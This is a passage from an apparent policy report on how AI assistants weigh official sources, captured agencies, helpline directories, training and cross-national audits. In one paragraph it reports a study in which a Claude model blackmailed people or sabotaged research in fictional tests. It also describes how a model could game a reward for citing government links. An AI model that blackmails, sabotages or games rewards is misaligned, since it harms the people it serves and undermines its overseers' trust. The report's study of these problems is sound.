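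The language of the question caused these differences, since nothing else about the question changed. State media may be why language matters, but this is less certain. People who write in Chinese may think well of China without state influence. But several models' answers were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, with no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. Patriotism doesn't explain the favourable answers about North Korea, but friendly coverage in China's state media might.

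The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its government compared with their answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the two sets of answers were about equally favourable, or the local-language ones were slightly more critical. This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from the others in many ways. But the pattern disappeared for questions about the United States or China in the same languages, so these languages don't simply produce more favourable answers whatever the country.

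Companies had retired the models in the paper by the time it came out. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that the findings held when the researchers reran the audits on newer models, including GPT-5.5. According to *Cross-National Audit*, which describes the rerun across countries, they left out questions that a model refused to answer. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the questions, so this hardly affects its result, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so its result covers only about two thirds of them.

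Newer models also completed more of the state's phrases from memory, but the size of the increase is uncertain because the researchers changed the test. *Memorization Evidence* explains that they told the newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write up to four times as much. Comparing state phrases with ordinary web phrases within one model is fairer, and in that comparison the models still tend to remember the state's phrases better.

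These studies measured how favourable the answers were, but not whether they were true or whether a model could tell that an agency had become unreliable. Still, someone in Tashkent who asks in Uzbek whether the government's figures are sound will probably get a more favourable answer than someone who asks in English. An assistant could ask itself the question in both languages and treat a large difference as a warning. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would expose captured agencies, and the English answer could be the mistaken one.

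### A preference for official names

Models also favour official sources in the text they read while answering. *Whose Facts Win?* tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and found that they rank governments above newspapers and newspapers above individuals. Each question was about an invented person, building or product, so the model couldn't know the answer. It had to choose between two tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. Any consistent preference therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the tables.

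The researchers first recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer when neither table had a source. Then they attributed one table to, for example, the civil registry of an invented town, and the other to an invented social media user. They defined source preference as the change in probability. If a model assigned the registry's date a probability of 50% without sources and 60% with them, its preference for the registry over the user would be 10 percentage points. They showed each pair of tables in both orders, because models often favour whichever comes first.

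Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. This ranking held when the researchers added "Can't be answered", the best answer available. Most models gave that option a low probability, and one with 32 billion parameters gave it only 0.2%.

The ranking reversed when the social media user's table appeared twice. All 13 models then sided with the user over the government, although the second copy came from the same account and added no evidence. The second copy moved the preference by about 30 points on average. Two different users with a table each moved it by 34 points, but naming both users above a single table moved it by only 6. The models were therefore responding much more to the repeated text than to the number of people who agreed. Telling them to ignore repetition usually wasn't enough, though further training of one model removed most of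 the effect.

A government that controls its press can benefit from both tendencies. Its announcement has an official name on it, and a web search may return a dozen newspapers that reprinted it, while an independent statistician who disagrees has probably published once.

None of this can show whether a model would trust a real institution less after it was captured. The invented registry has no history and can't lose its independence or dismiss its staff, so a model that trusts it more than it trusts a stranger is making a reasonable guess. A model that would notice capture could get the same score as one that never would. Telling them apart would require a real institution that became less reliable at a known time, and questions whose answers can be checked without relying on it. A good model would trust the institution's earlier statements more than its later ones, at least on the subject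 where it went wrong. The researchers note that institutions can be captured, and they don't recommend the ranking they found.

### Tests with track records and real sources

Some models defer more to a source when the prompt says it has a better record. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed wrong answers to a source and told models how often that source was right. Gemma, an open model from Google, accepted 1.3% of the wrong answers when the source was described as right 20% of the time, and 58.6% when it was described as right 90% of the time. For Claude, the figures were 2.6% and 20.3%. GPT-5.4 barely responded to the stated record.

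In practice a page doesn't come with its error rate, so the model has to know the source's record or look it up. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested this with 132 real news outlets. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as how many pupils Angola had per teacher in 1984, then asked again after telling the model that a named outlet had given a different figure. A model that used outlets' records well would have changed its answers more for reliable outlets than for unreliable ones. The models barely did better than chance at this, and an outlet's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much influence. Newer and larger models were no better, but the newest one tested was GPT-5, so current models may differ. Asking a model to rate the outlet's reliability before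 it answered helped somewhat.

The outlets' ratings in this test were fixed, so no outlet became better or worse. A single rating also can't capture a body that is reliable on one subject and unreliable on another, as *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) points out. The CDC may be such a body, because its measles counts are sound but its autism page may not be.

A reputation that a model learns from old text will also lag behind events. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that process images have built-in credibility ratings for news brands, some of which match professional ratings poorly. If models rate public agencies in the same way, decades of praise for the CDC would outweigh a few months of criticism.

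Official-looking labels make the problem worse. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), seven of eight models abandoned 45% to 88% of their correct trivia answers when a note attributed a wrong answer to "the verified source". *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models were especially likely to accept a false claim presented as the official result of a lookup tool. An assistant that searches the web gets a captured agency's page in much the same form.

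There seems to be no published test of whether models defer less to a real official body after it has been captured. The closest tests measure models' agreement with such bodies. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026) compared 35 models' responses with 142 recommendations from the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises on screening and other preventive care. This is a sensible test while the panel does its job well. But if a government replaced the members and the advice got worse, a model that rejected the worse advice would score lower.

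### Signs that a model could look for

Without such a test, a developer could still tell a model which warning signs to look for. The most useful sign is probably a reversal without new evidence. AM 920 The Answer's *CDC website changed to contradict scientific conclusion that vaccines don't cause autism* reports that the agency's revised page cited no new research. Debra Houry, a senior official who had resigned that August, asked several CDC scientists about the change, and none had known about it.

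The health department did give reasons, however. Its spokesman told CBS News that the page now reflected "gold standard science". A model that only checked for an explanation would find one here, so it would also need to check whether the explanation included evidence that reviewers hadn't already considered.

Honest bodies also change their advice, as the American Academy of Pediatrics did on peanuts. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 revisions to medical recommendations and gave 14 models the updated guidance. The models often recognised that the guidance had changed without fully applying the change. Even for the strongest model, the gap between recognising and fully applying revisions was 20.1 percentage points. Teaching models to distrust reversals could widen that gap. It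 could also make them distrust a captured agency that has recovered, because restoring the old text of the CDC's page would be a reversal too. And it could miss a body that was never independent, which may not reverse itself at all.

Dismissals of reviewers can give an earlier warning of capture, as the removals from the CDC's vaccine committee did. But governments also dismiss people for misconduct, or to repair an agency that their predecessors damaged. The model also has to learn of the dismissal. Reporters covered the CDC removals within hours, but the sacking of a statistician in Turkmenistan may never be reported. This sign is therefore least reliable where the state controls the press, and a model shouldn't treat a lack of reported dismissals as evidence of independence.

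A model could also compare a body with its peers. CHOC, a children's hospital in California, noted that the American Academy of Pediatrics' schedule was closer to the standard one than the CDC's shortened version was. But national schedules often differ for good reasons, and a model may be wrong about what other countries recommend. In a supplement to their paper, Waight and colleagues asked three models, in local languages, when children in 59 countries should get each vaccine dose. The models gave the American timing more often than any other. Even for doses that a country schedules differently, they gave the American timing between 50.8% and 68.8% of the time. A model that treated disagreement with its own recall as a sign of capture could therefore flag a health ministry only because its schedule differs from the American one.

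Several signs of capture together are stronger evidence than one, but not by as much as it appears, because they often have the same cause. A new government that wants to capture an agency will replace its leaders, and they will rewrite its pages and fall out with its peers. A new government that wants to rescue an agency may do all of this too. If Venezuela gets an honest electoral council, its members will be new and will probably contradict the old council about 2024. Publishing the tally sheets would distinguish the honest council from a captured one much better than any of these changes.

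### Overriding a page or disclosing a conflict

If most official pages are sound, even a fairly good detector would wrongly flag many of them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 official pages are wrong, and that a model flags 80% of the wrong pages and 5% of the sound ones. It would flag 40 wrong pages and about 48 sound ones, so fewer than half of its flags would be right. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured either rate for a real model.

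If the assistant overrides every page it flags, users are worse off than if it had no detector. Assume one person reads each page, and the assistant's own answer is right when the page is wrong and wrong when the page is sound. Overriding fixes 40 wrong answers but creates about 48 new ones. Another 10 users get wrong answers from pages the model failed to flag, for a total of about 58, compared with 50 if the assistant had repeated every page.

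The assistant could instead report what the page says and mention what conflicts with it. Suppose this stops half the users who would otherwise believe a wrong page from believing it, and that needless doubt about a sound page does a tenth as much harm as a wrong answer. In the table, one wrong answer has a harm of 1.

| What the assistant does with a flagged page | Harm from wrong pages | Harm from sound pages | Total |
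|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats it | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Overrides it | 10 | 47.5 | 57.5 |
| Discloses a conflict | 30 | 4.75 | 34.75 |

Disclosure does best here because a mistaken flag does little harm, since the user still gets the correct statement and can check it. This result depends on how much harm needless doubt is assumed to do. If it did more than about 42% as much harm as a wrong answer, disclosure would be worse than repeating the page. Doubt could do that much harm if a parent put off a measles vaccine during an outbreak because an assistant had raised a conflict that wasn't real.

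With the same detector, overriding reduces wrong answers only if more than about 6% of pages are wrong. If 300 of the 1,000 pages were wrong, it would cut wrong answers from 300 to 95. An assistant might therefore have good reason to override an agency's health pages after political appointees rewrote them. But the agency's sound pages would show many of the same warning signs, so the model would probably flag more than 5% of them by mistake.

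An assistant has little reason to override an official voter registration deadline, because a voter who follows a mistaken correction could lose her vote. If the official date looks wrong, the assistant can give it and tell her to check with the election office.

A disclosure is also safer if it describes what happened instead of calling the body captured. For example, the statement that the CDC's revised page cited no new research would be true even if the model were wrong to suspect capture. To avoid false balance, the assistant should also say what the large studies found.

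## How a rule of deference could be written and trained

A developer that wants its assistant to disclose a conflict with an official page without overruling the page has to write that rule in terms a model can learn. OpenAI and Anthropic have published principles on honesty and balance, but neither seems to have published a procedure for choosing between official sources. The procedure below is this report's own, based on the five views and the evidence on how models behave, and nobody has tested it.

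1. **Classify the question.** Decide whether it is about a rule, about evidence, or both. If it is both, split it.
2. **Establish the jurisdiction.** Use what the user has said about where they live, work or vote. If the answer depends on the place and the place is unclear, ask, or begin the answer by stating the place assumed.
3. **Find the competent authority.** For a rule, this is the office whose decision binds the user. For evidence, look for the best studies or records, and treat any agency's statement as a report on them.
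4. **Check for conflicts.** Look for a court order that changes the rule, a rival body that claims the same power, and evidence that contradicts the office on a question of fact.
5. **Answer.** Name the body, give the date of the information, and mention any disagreement that could change what the user does or believes.

### Three worked cases

Suppose a woman in Pittsburgh asks in September 2026 when voter registration closes. This is a question about a rule, the place is Pennsylvania, and the state's Department of State publishes the deadline. The lawsuits over undated ballot envelopes don't affect the deadline, so the assistant leaves them out. It tells her that registration for the 3 November election closes on 19 October, according to the department's website that day. Most questions about rules are this simple, and the procedure adds little to an ordinary search except the name of the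 source and the date it was checked.

Suppose a mother asks whether the MMR vaccine causes autism and doesn't say where she lives. The assistant can skip the second step, because the answer is the same everywhere, and go to the large studies, which found no link. The check for conflicts turns up the CDC's revised page. If she lives in the United States or has quoted the page, she needs to know what it says and that it cited no new research. If she is writing from Leeds and hasn't mentioned the CDC, the assistant should probably leave the page out, because she had no reason to come across it and people who read the revised text in Böhm's experiment judged vaccines riskier.

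A question about who won Venezuela's 2024 election has to be split into whom the electoral council declared the winner and how people voted. The check for conflicts finds a court ruling that supports the council and tally sheets that contradict it. The assistant might write:

> Venezuela's National Electoral Council declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, and the Supreme Court upheld the result. The council never published results by polling station. The opposition collected tally sheets from about 82% of polling stations, and they show Edmundo González with more than twice as many votes as Maduro. Outside experts found the official security features on the sheets they examined. González never took office. Delcy Rodríguez has been acting president since January 2026.

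An allegation of fraud shouldn't lead the assistant to answer this way unless there is evidence for it. Donald Trump alleged fraud after the 2020 US election, but courts rejected nearly all the lawsuits, and Georgia's hand count confirmed Joe Biden's win there. The assistant should answer that Biden won, and mention Trump's dispute only if the user asks about it.

### Where the five views would change the procedure

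People who want the legally responsible office to decide would leave evidence questions out of the procedure and limit the fourth step to court orders and higher law. Supporters of scientific consensus would change the third step so that, on evidence questions, the assistant looks for the position of the relevant scientific and professional societies instead of judging the studies itself.

Those who accept whichever government is in control would also change the third step. The assistant would look for the office that actually runs the place and search for rival claimants only when a user needed a document to be valid abroad. Those who think a body must earn deference would have the assistant also check the body's record of independence and openness in the fourth step, before repeating its factual claims. Supporters of weighing the evidence disagree about the last step. Some want the assistant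 to give a conclusion, and others want it to list who holds which position.

None of these changes would alter the answer about registration in Pittsburgh, so a developer can adopt the procedure for undisputed rules, which are a large share of what people ask about, without first deciding which view is right.

### A fixed rule, a directory or general judgement

A developer could carry out these steps in three ways. It could write a fixed rule, such as "for registration deadlines, use the state's election office". It could pay someone to maintain a directory that lists the right body for each matter and place. Or it could train the model to use general judgement.

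| | Cost | Speed of update | Resistance to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Cheap to write, but exceptions pile up | Slow once trained into a model | Hard for users to argue with, but a government can capture the office it names |
| Directory | High, and never ends | Hours, if somebody notices the change | Users can't alter an entry, but governments can lobby whoever maintains it |
| General judgement | High to train and test, low for each new case | Immediate if the model reads current sources | Differs greatly between models |

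Anthropic discussed part of this trade-off when it announced Claude's constitution in January 2026. It accepts that rules make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test, but warns that a model can apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated. It mostly prefers to explain its reasons and rely on the model's judgement, but keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes behaviours. OpenAI combines rules that nobody can override, defaults that users and developers can change, and rubrics that list what to consider in unclear cases.

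Deference probably needs a mixture of fixed rules, a directory and judgement. The law determines which office sets a deadline, and this rarely changes, so a fixed rule works well. Web addresses, phone numbers and current court orders change too often for a trained rule, so they belong in a directory. Judgement is hard to avoid when an office's factual claim conflicts with the evidence, because no list can anticipate every claim. A user's insistence can also do the most damage in these cases, since some models drop their claims under challenge far more readily than others.

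### Crisis helpline directories

Crisis helplines are an example of a maintained directory working at scale. ChatGPT and Claude both get their helpline listings from ThroughLine and choose among them by the user's location. Anthropic says that a classifier, a small separate model, scans Claude's conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When it finds them, a banner shows local services, such as Samaritans in Britain. Claude's system prompt also includes instructions for handling such conversations, and reinforcement learning rewards it for appropriate answers.

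ThroughLine says it gets its information directly from helplines and regularly asks them for it again. It tests selected links, phone numbers and text numbers, audits the data by country and topic, and makes daily corrections based on what helplines tell it. It also scores each service on nine points to decide whether it is a legitimate, active helpline, and a service has to pass at least the seventh stage. ThroughLine gives more detail on these criteria only on request and mentions no outside auditor. Since both companies use its data, one wrong entry could reach users of both assistants.

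The Wroclaw study found that models do much worse when left to recall a hotline number themselves. PsyPost reports another study in which ChatGPT kept giving an outdated American hotline number instead of 988, a fairly mild mistake because the old number still connects callers. Futurism tested Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, and found that some of the hotline numbers it gave had the wrong number of digits. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) points out that sending someone to a closed or nonexistent helpline can deepen their distress.

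A list compiled by people can still be unreliable, though. In 2019, *Suicide prevention and depression apps' suicide risk assessment and management* reported faulty helpline numbers in six of 69 apps. According to ThroughLine's *Connect your global community to real-time crisis support in 100+ countries*, half the information on some commonly used helpline websites is out of date, but ThroughLine sells an alternative, so it has a reason to stress this.

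A directory also needs a fallback for countries that have no helpline. ThroughLine estimates that only a quarter of countries with under a million people have one, and that up to 52 countries have legal restrictions on suicide. In some of those countries, an assistant that referred a suicidal user to the police could expose them to prosecution. The directory's maintainers therefore have to research the fallback as carefully as the helplines.

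An assistant with a perfect directory would still need a rule for when to use it. Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Please Reach Out*, gave eight models 840 short messages about symptoms of depression and anxiety at four levels of severity. Referrals to professionals and helplines rose sharply once a message mentioned any symptom, but the models differed widely in how they responded as symptoms got worse. Telling a model to play a fictional character substantially reduced its referrals. A banner triggered by a separate classifier is less exposed to this problem, because the classifier isn't playing the character. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner won't reappear for about two hours after a user sees it, so the model's own reply still matters. Benson and colleagues note that researchers and clinicians have no widely accepted standard for how a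 model should respond.

Official bodies are harder to list than helplines because naming one election office as competent can deny another's claim. A directory of authorities would need to record the matter each body decides, its territory, the law that gives it power, any rival body or relevant court order, and the date somebody last checked the entry. For births in northern Cyprus, it would list the northern registry and note that offices abroad may not accept its certificates.

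### How a specification enters training

A directory can supply names and dates, but a model has to learn the rest of the procedure. Developers have described several ways to train models to follow a written document. Anthropic has Claude produce much of the training material: documents that explain Claude's constitution, conversations in which it matters, replies that fit it, and rankings of possible replies. Anthropic trains later models on this material.

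In December 2024 OpenAI described a method called deliberative alignment, which starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. For each conversation, OpenAI puts the relevant part of the specification in the system prompt, and the model reasons about the rules and answers. OpenAI then deletes the specification from the record and fine-tunes the model on what remains, so that the model learns to recall the rules without being shown them. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) adds that a reward model, which scores answers, filters the examples before fine-tuning, and that developers often use reinforcement learning afterwards to improve the model.

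To teach the procedure this way, a developer could collect questions about deadlines, vaccines and elections from many countries, give a model the five steps and have it answer them, then discard the poor answers and train on the rest. The examples should include reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a Claude model from blackmailing people or sabotaging research in fictional scenarios. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour cut the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%, but the rate fell to about 3% when the replies also reasoned about ethics and values.

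The same researchers got a similar result from a much smaller set of conversations in which users asked for advice on ethical dilemmas. They divided the constitution into sections, generated a dilemma for each section and had Claude improve the dilemma. Claude then drafted a reply and rewrote it using the relevant section. When they left out the rewrite, the rate of bad behaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

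These figures concern blackmail, which has little to do with election offices, so they don't predict how well a model would learn the procedure. But an example that only shows an assistant accepting a state's deadline and rejecting an agency's claim about autism could teach the model to trust states and distrust agencies. The example should also explain that the state can set its deadline, but no agency can decide what causes autism.

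Kutasov and colleagues also found that models learned facts about the constitution better from documents than from conversations. Documents might therefore be a good way to teach the procedure, but they would be a poor way to teach the names of current officials or this year's deadlines, since the model would keep the old ones after they changed.

Preference training, in which a grader scores a model's answers and training favours the better ones, could reinforce the last step. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes basing the reward on written rules, which avoids collecting large amounts of human feedback. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a grader built for testing models. A developer could adapt it for training. The grader receives the whole Model Spec, the conversation, and a short rubric for that prompt. It scores the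 answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median is at least 6. Guo and Wolfe checked each rubric against sample answers that people had labelled compliant or not. For the voter in Pittsburgh, a rubric might require the date 19 October and the name of the Department of State.

Some training may carry over to situations that developers never wrote examples for. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded traits such as truthfulness and admitting uncertainty. Their model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than one given the same amount of training without examples that rewarded these traits. It still improved on health questions when they left out all the health and science examples. A model trained to be candid about uncertainty might well be candid about a disputed ministry too,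 but it would still need to know which ministry was competent.

The directory and the system prompt can cover information that changes too quickly for training to keep up. The model could query the directory by matter and place, and the system prompt could supply today's date, the user's approximate location and temporary notices about court orders. A developer can edit a notice within hours. But a model may not fully follow instructions in its prompt. For example, a prompt telling models to ignore repeated text usually failed to restore their original preferences.

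### Training a model to ignore repetition

That failure led Schuster and colleagues to try fine-tuning in *Whose Facts Win?*. They wanted a model to trust a source to the same degree whether its claim appeared once or twice. They worked with Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, as follows:

1. They kept one copy of the model unchanged as a "teacher" and added a small set of trainable weights to another copy, the "student".
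2. They took 1,500 pairs of conflicting tables about 12 invented entities and attributed the tables to newspapers or individuals.
3. They made two prompts from each pair. One showed each table once, and the other repeated one of the tables.
4. They recorded the probabilities that the teacher gave to the two answers when nothing was repeated.
5. They trained the student to match those probabilities on both prompts.
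6. They trained it for another 200 steps on the unrepeated prompts alone, to preserve the original preferences between sources.

In the fifth step, training reduces this quantity:

Loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and larger the more they differ. If the teacher gives a newspaper's date a probability of 60%, and the student gives it only 30% after seeing the rival date twice, the second term is large and training pushes the student back towards 60%.

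They tested the student on 361 other entities, with government and social media sources that it hadn't seen in training, and added a prompt to consider credibility. When a government table conflicted with an unattributed one, repetition originally shifted the model's preference by 45.9 percentage points. That shift fell by 79.2%, to an average of 9.55 points over seven training runs. Without repetition, the preference for the government table fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, keeping 72.5% of its original size. Against social media, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%, and the preference for government rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

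This would help an assistant whose search returns a dozen reprints of one announcement. But the training preserves the teacher's existing preferences, so a captured ministry would still benefit from its official name. The student may also give too little weight to real agreement, because the training doesn't teach it to distinguish copies from independent reports. A developer could add examples in which two bodies examined the evidence separately, and set a target that gives their agreement more weight. Nobody has shown that the method works on a large model, in other languages or on ordinary web pages.

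### Failures to expect

Graders from one country are likely to reward that country's assumptions. An American grader may not notice that an answer about registering to vote in Kenya names the wrong office, and may prefer whichever answer sounds more familiar. Model graders can have the same problem, since models often assume American rules. A critic in Lawfare calls Claude's constitution aggressively "WEIRD", meaning Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, so a grader that applied it might share that outlook. General graders can also misjudge unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they selected training examples with their usual preference model than with a judge told exactly what to look for. People who know a country's institutions should therefore write the rubrics for it and name the right office in them.

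A reward for citing any government website would be easy to compute, but a model could exploit it by adding an official link to every answer, whether or not the page supported the answer. For a question about New York's registration deadline, a Justice Department page would receive the same reward as the state election board's. The reward would also penalise correct links, because some American counties run their election sites on commercial domains. A better grader would open the page, confirm that it contained the answer, and check that the body that published it had authority over the matter.

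Directories go out of date without anyone noticing, particularly in small countries with few users to complain. Each entry could carry an expiry date, such as the day after an election or, for a health agency, a few months ahead. After that date the assistant would tell users that nobody had confirmed the entry recently.

A model can also lag behind its specification. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec for behaviour it expects within the next three months, and says that training can fall behind or accidentally teach something inconsistent with the spec. No training covers every case, and a model that gives the right answers for the wrong reasons can fail in new situations. A developer that published a rule of deference would therefore need to say which models it had trained on the rule.

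### Who approves changes, and how a body could appeal

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Anthropic asked outside experts in fields such as law, philosophy and theology to comment on its constitution. These arrangements suit a document of general principles, but a rule of deference would also require hundreds of small decisions about particular official bodies.

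The approval needed to change an entry could depend on how much harm a mistake would do. An editor could correct a phone number after calling it. Replacing the competent authority for a matter should require a lawyer who knows the country and a citation to its law. A decision to check an agency's factual claims more closely is the most political, so it should require published reasons and approval from a panel that includes people from outside the developer. Staff who negotiate with governments shouldn't sit on that panel. The developer could also publish any request a government makes about an entry.

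When a court issues an order on the eve of an election, there is no time for a panel to review it. An on-call lawyer could add a temporary notice to the system prompt. The notice would expire after two days unless a second person confirmed it.

Official bodies also need a way to challenge an entry. ThroughLine invites helplines to apply to join its directory, but an official body may also want to correct its own entry or a rival's. It could submit a statute, a court order or data to reviewers who hadn't made the original decision, and get a written answer by a fixed date. If the CDC objected to an assistant's statement that its revised page cited no new research, it could identify a study for the reviewers to check. Voters and patients should be able to use the same process, since wrong entries harm them.

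Rival bodies would probably use appeals against each other. If the northern Cypriot administration asked an AI developer to remove the Republic of Cyprus's land registry from its list of sources, the administration would have to show that the entry was wrong about what the registry does. Arguing that the Republic had no right to the land wouldn't be enough, because someone buying a villa there would still need to know that the Republic's courts might order it demolished.

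## How deference could be audited across regions

An auditor needs reference answers to mark an assistant's responses against. For elections, auditors usually take these answers from official pages. States United, for example, checked each claim against state election websites. This method fails when a page is wrong, because the auditor gives a model credit for repeating the error and marks it down for correcting it, so the audit can't detect misplaced deference to the page.

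Pennsylvania's page for the November 2026 election left out the court ruling that protected undated ballots, so auditors who relied on that page would have passed a model that told voters an undated ballot would not be counted. De la Fuente and colleagues also read reporting on lawsuits and new laws when they compiled their answers, so they could mark such responses as outdated.

Official links cause a similar problem. In Hendrix's *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026), Larry Norden of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes the center's test of chatbots on election conspiracy theories. About a third of the responses contained broken links or misleading citations, and many of the broken links led to federal pages that the Trump administration had taken down. An auditor who counts every dead link as the model's mistake is partly measuring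 the government's removal of pages. Norden didn't know what assistants should do when formerly trusted agencies publish bad information, and an auditor who uses those agencies as an answer key faces the same problem.

### Building a better answer key

An auditor can start by writing separate answer keys for questions about rules and questions about evidence. A lawyer who knows the country writes the rule key from the statute and any court orders, treating the government office's web page as a report of the rule that may contain mistakes. Specialists write the evidence key from the studies and record how strong they are, without counting an agency's conclusion as a study. A question that involves both gets an entry in each key. For Venezuela's 2024 election, the rule key would list Maduro as the declared winner, and the evidence key would list the totals from the tally sheets.

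As with training rubrics, each country's entries need a panel that includes people who live there. News organisations have shown that this is practical. In a study described by the German broadcaster DW, media organisations from 18 countries applied one method to 3,000 answers from four assistants. A panel for deference would also need some outsiders, because local officials may share their government's interest in the answer. If the members still disagree after reading the same documents, the key should record both positions, because a vote among them can't settle a question such as who governs northern Cyprus.

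Finally, the auditor should save a dated copy of every page that the key is based on or that a model cites. Otherwise, nobody can tell a month later whether the model misread the page or the office changed it.

### The authorities behind a vaccine benchmark

A benchmark published in *npj Vaccines* in June 2026 shows how much an answer key depends on which bodies its makers choose as sources. In *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge*, Chen, Wass and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 1,886 multiple-choice questions about 14 vaccines in English, Spanish and Chinese. They drew most of the English questions from the CDC, the WHO, UNICEF, the Africa CDC, the American Medical Association and Immunize.org. For the Chinese questions, they added national and regional government institutions. GPT-4 turned the authorities' questions and answers into multiple-choice form,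 and a public health expert revised or discarded the faulty ones.

The other 422 English questions came from published surveys. Chen and colleagues discarded any survey question whose answer they couldn't verify through public health authorities. This is a reasonable way to avoid bad questions, but it also excludes questions the authorities haven't addressed, and the benchmark can't detect a mistake that the authorities share.

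The choice of authorities mattered less while they agreed. Chen's *benchmark vaccine knowledge dataset* (2024), apparently an earlier version, dates from November 2024, and the last tests took place in July 2025, four months before the CDC rewrote its autism page. Anyone rebuilding the answer key from the same authorities today would find the CDC and the WHO in conflict. The models did best on questions about misconceptions, getting 93.0% right, but a new key based only on the CDC could mark some of those answers wrong. About 42% of the questions concerned dosing and recommendations, where the right answer can depend on the country. Accepting only one answer to such a question is unfair unless the question names the country.

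The benchmark also shows how easily an auditor can mistake the effect of a prompt for a language gap. Average accuracy was 86.0% in English, 83.7% in Spanish and 80.0% in Chinese. But the whole Spanish shortfall came from one condition, in which the researchers told the models to reason step by step and their Spanish score fell to 70.6%. With plain prompts, the models did better in Spanish (90.3%) than in English (85.0%).

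The Spanish and Chinese questions weren't translations of the English ones either, so they may have been harder or easier. When Chen and colleagues gave two models 100 matched questions in all three languages, the differences between languages were small, and tests found no significant difference between English and Chinese. A hundred questions are too few to rule out a modest gap, but an auditor who used unmatched questions could have reported a much larger one.

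### How the rubric decides the verdict

In May 2026, Forum AI, an American evaluation start-up, reported that an answer about the midterms from a leading chatbot had a 90% chance of being materially flawed. In *Introducing NewsBench*, the company describes putting 3,136 prompts about the news to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and grading 12,542 responses. A response failed if it contained a factual error, leaned clearly towards one side or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet.

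Factual errors explain less than half of the 90% failure rate. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, a Bloomberg report, puts the share of election answers with at least one factual error at nearly 36%, so more than half of all election answers failed without one. Forum AI's announcement doesn't give rates of bias or state-media citation for election prompts alone. Across all topics, these were almost a quarter and about 15%, or about 40% combined. Election answers must have been much worse than average on one of these tests, or Forum AI also failed them for other poor sources. The Star quotes Forum AI as faulting "source selection", which could cover more than state media.

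The table compares this rubric with those of other audits.

| Audit | What counts as a failure | Answers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, election prompts | Factual error, partisan lean or poor source | 90% |
| Forum AI, election prompts | Factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Brennan Center, conspiracy theories | Inaccuracy or bad citation | Half |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, ordinary questions in English | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% |
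| de la Fuente and colleagues, the same answers | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, the same answers | Inaccurate | 6% |
| States United, second round | A claim that official state sites contradict | 0% |

The audits asked different questions, so the table can't show how much of the spread comes from the rubrics. But de la Fuente and colleagues' three figures all describe the same answers, yet the highest is nearly five times the lowest. Their audit and Forum AI's agree more closely on how the chatbots rank for accuracy. In both, OpenAI's came first and Google's second, ahead of Anthropic's and xAI's.

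An auditor could also raise or lower the overall error rate just by changing the mix of questions. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that Forum AI found factual errors in 26% of answers to evergreen prompts and 44% of answers about breaking news.

Forum AI's rule about state media is too blunt for an audit of deference. Claude cited the Chinese tabloid Global Times when asked what form of government the United States has, which is a poor choice, but Xinhua is a good source for what the Chinese government has announced. An audit should also score what a model cites separately from what it accepts, because citing an outlet is different from accepting its claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, using 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia.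 The chatbots did surprisingly well, though some AI summaries in search engines warranted more caution.

Requiring an answer to pass several tests also compounds the grader's mistakes. Forum AI used AI judges that agreed with its experts' consensus 86% of the time. If a judge wrongly failed sound answers 5% of the time on each of three tests (an invented figure), it would fail about 14% of sound answers overall. Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes refining the criteria until the experts' judgements were consistent. This works well for factual errors, but when an authority is contested, it could remove disagreement that the audit should record.

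### A design for testing deference

None of these audits tested whether a model defers too much or too little. To test this, an audit would need to vary the place, the language and the official page separately. Nobody has tried the design proposed below.

The auditor writes questions that have an equivalent in every country, such as when voter registration closes, where to register a birth, and whether the MMR vaccine causes autism. Translators put every country's questions into every language in the audit. If a model gets Kenya's voter registration deadline right in English but wrong in Spanish, the language probably caused the error. The countries should include some that share a language, such as Mexico and Honduras, and at least one place with rival authorities.

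Each question comes in three forms. One names the place, one gives no clue to it, and one gives conflicting clues, as with the American voter in Madrid.

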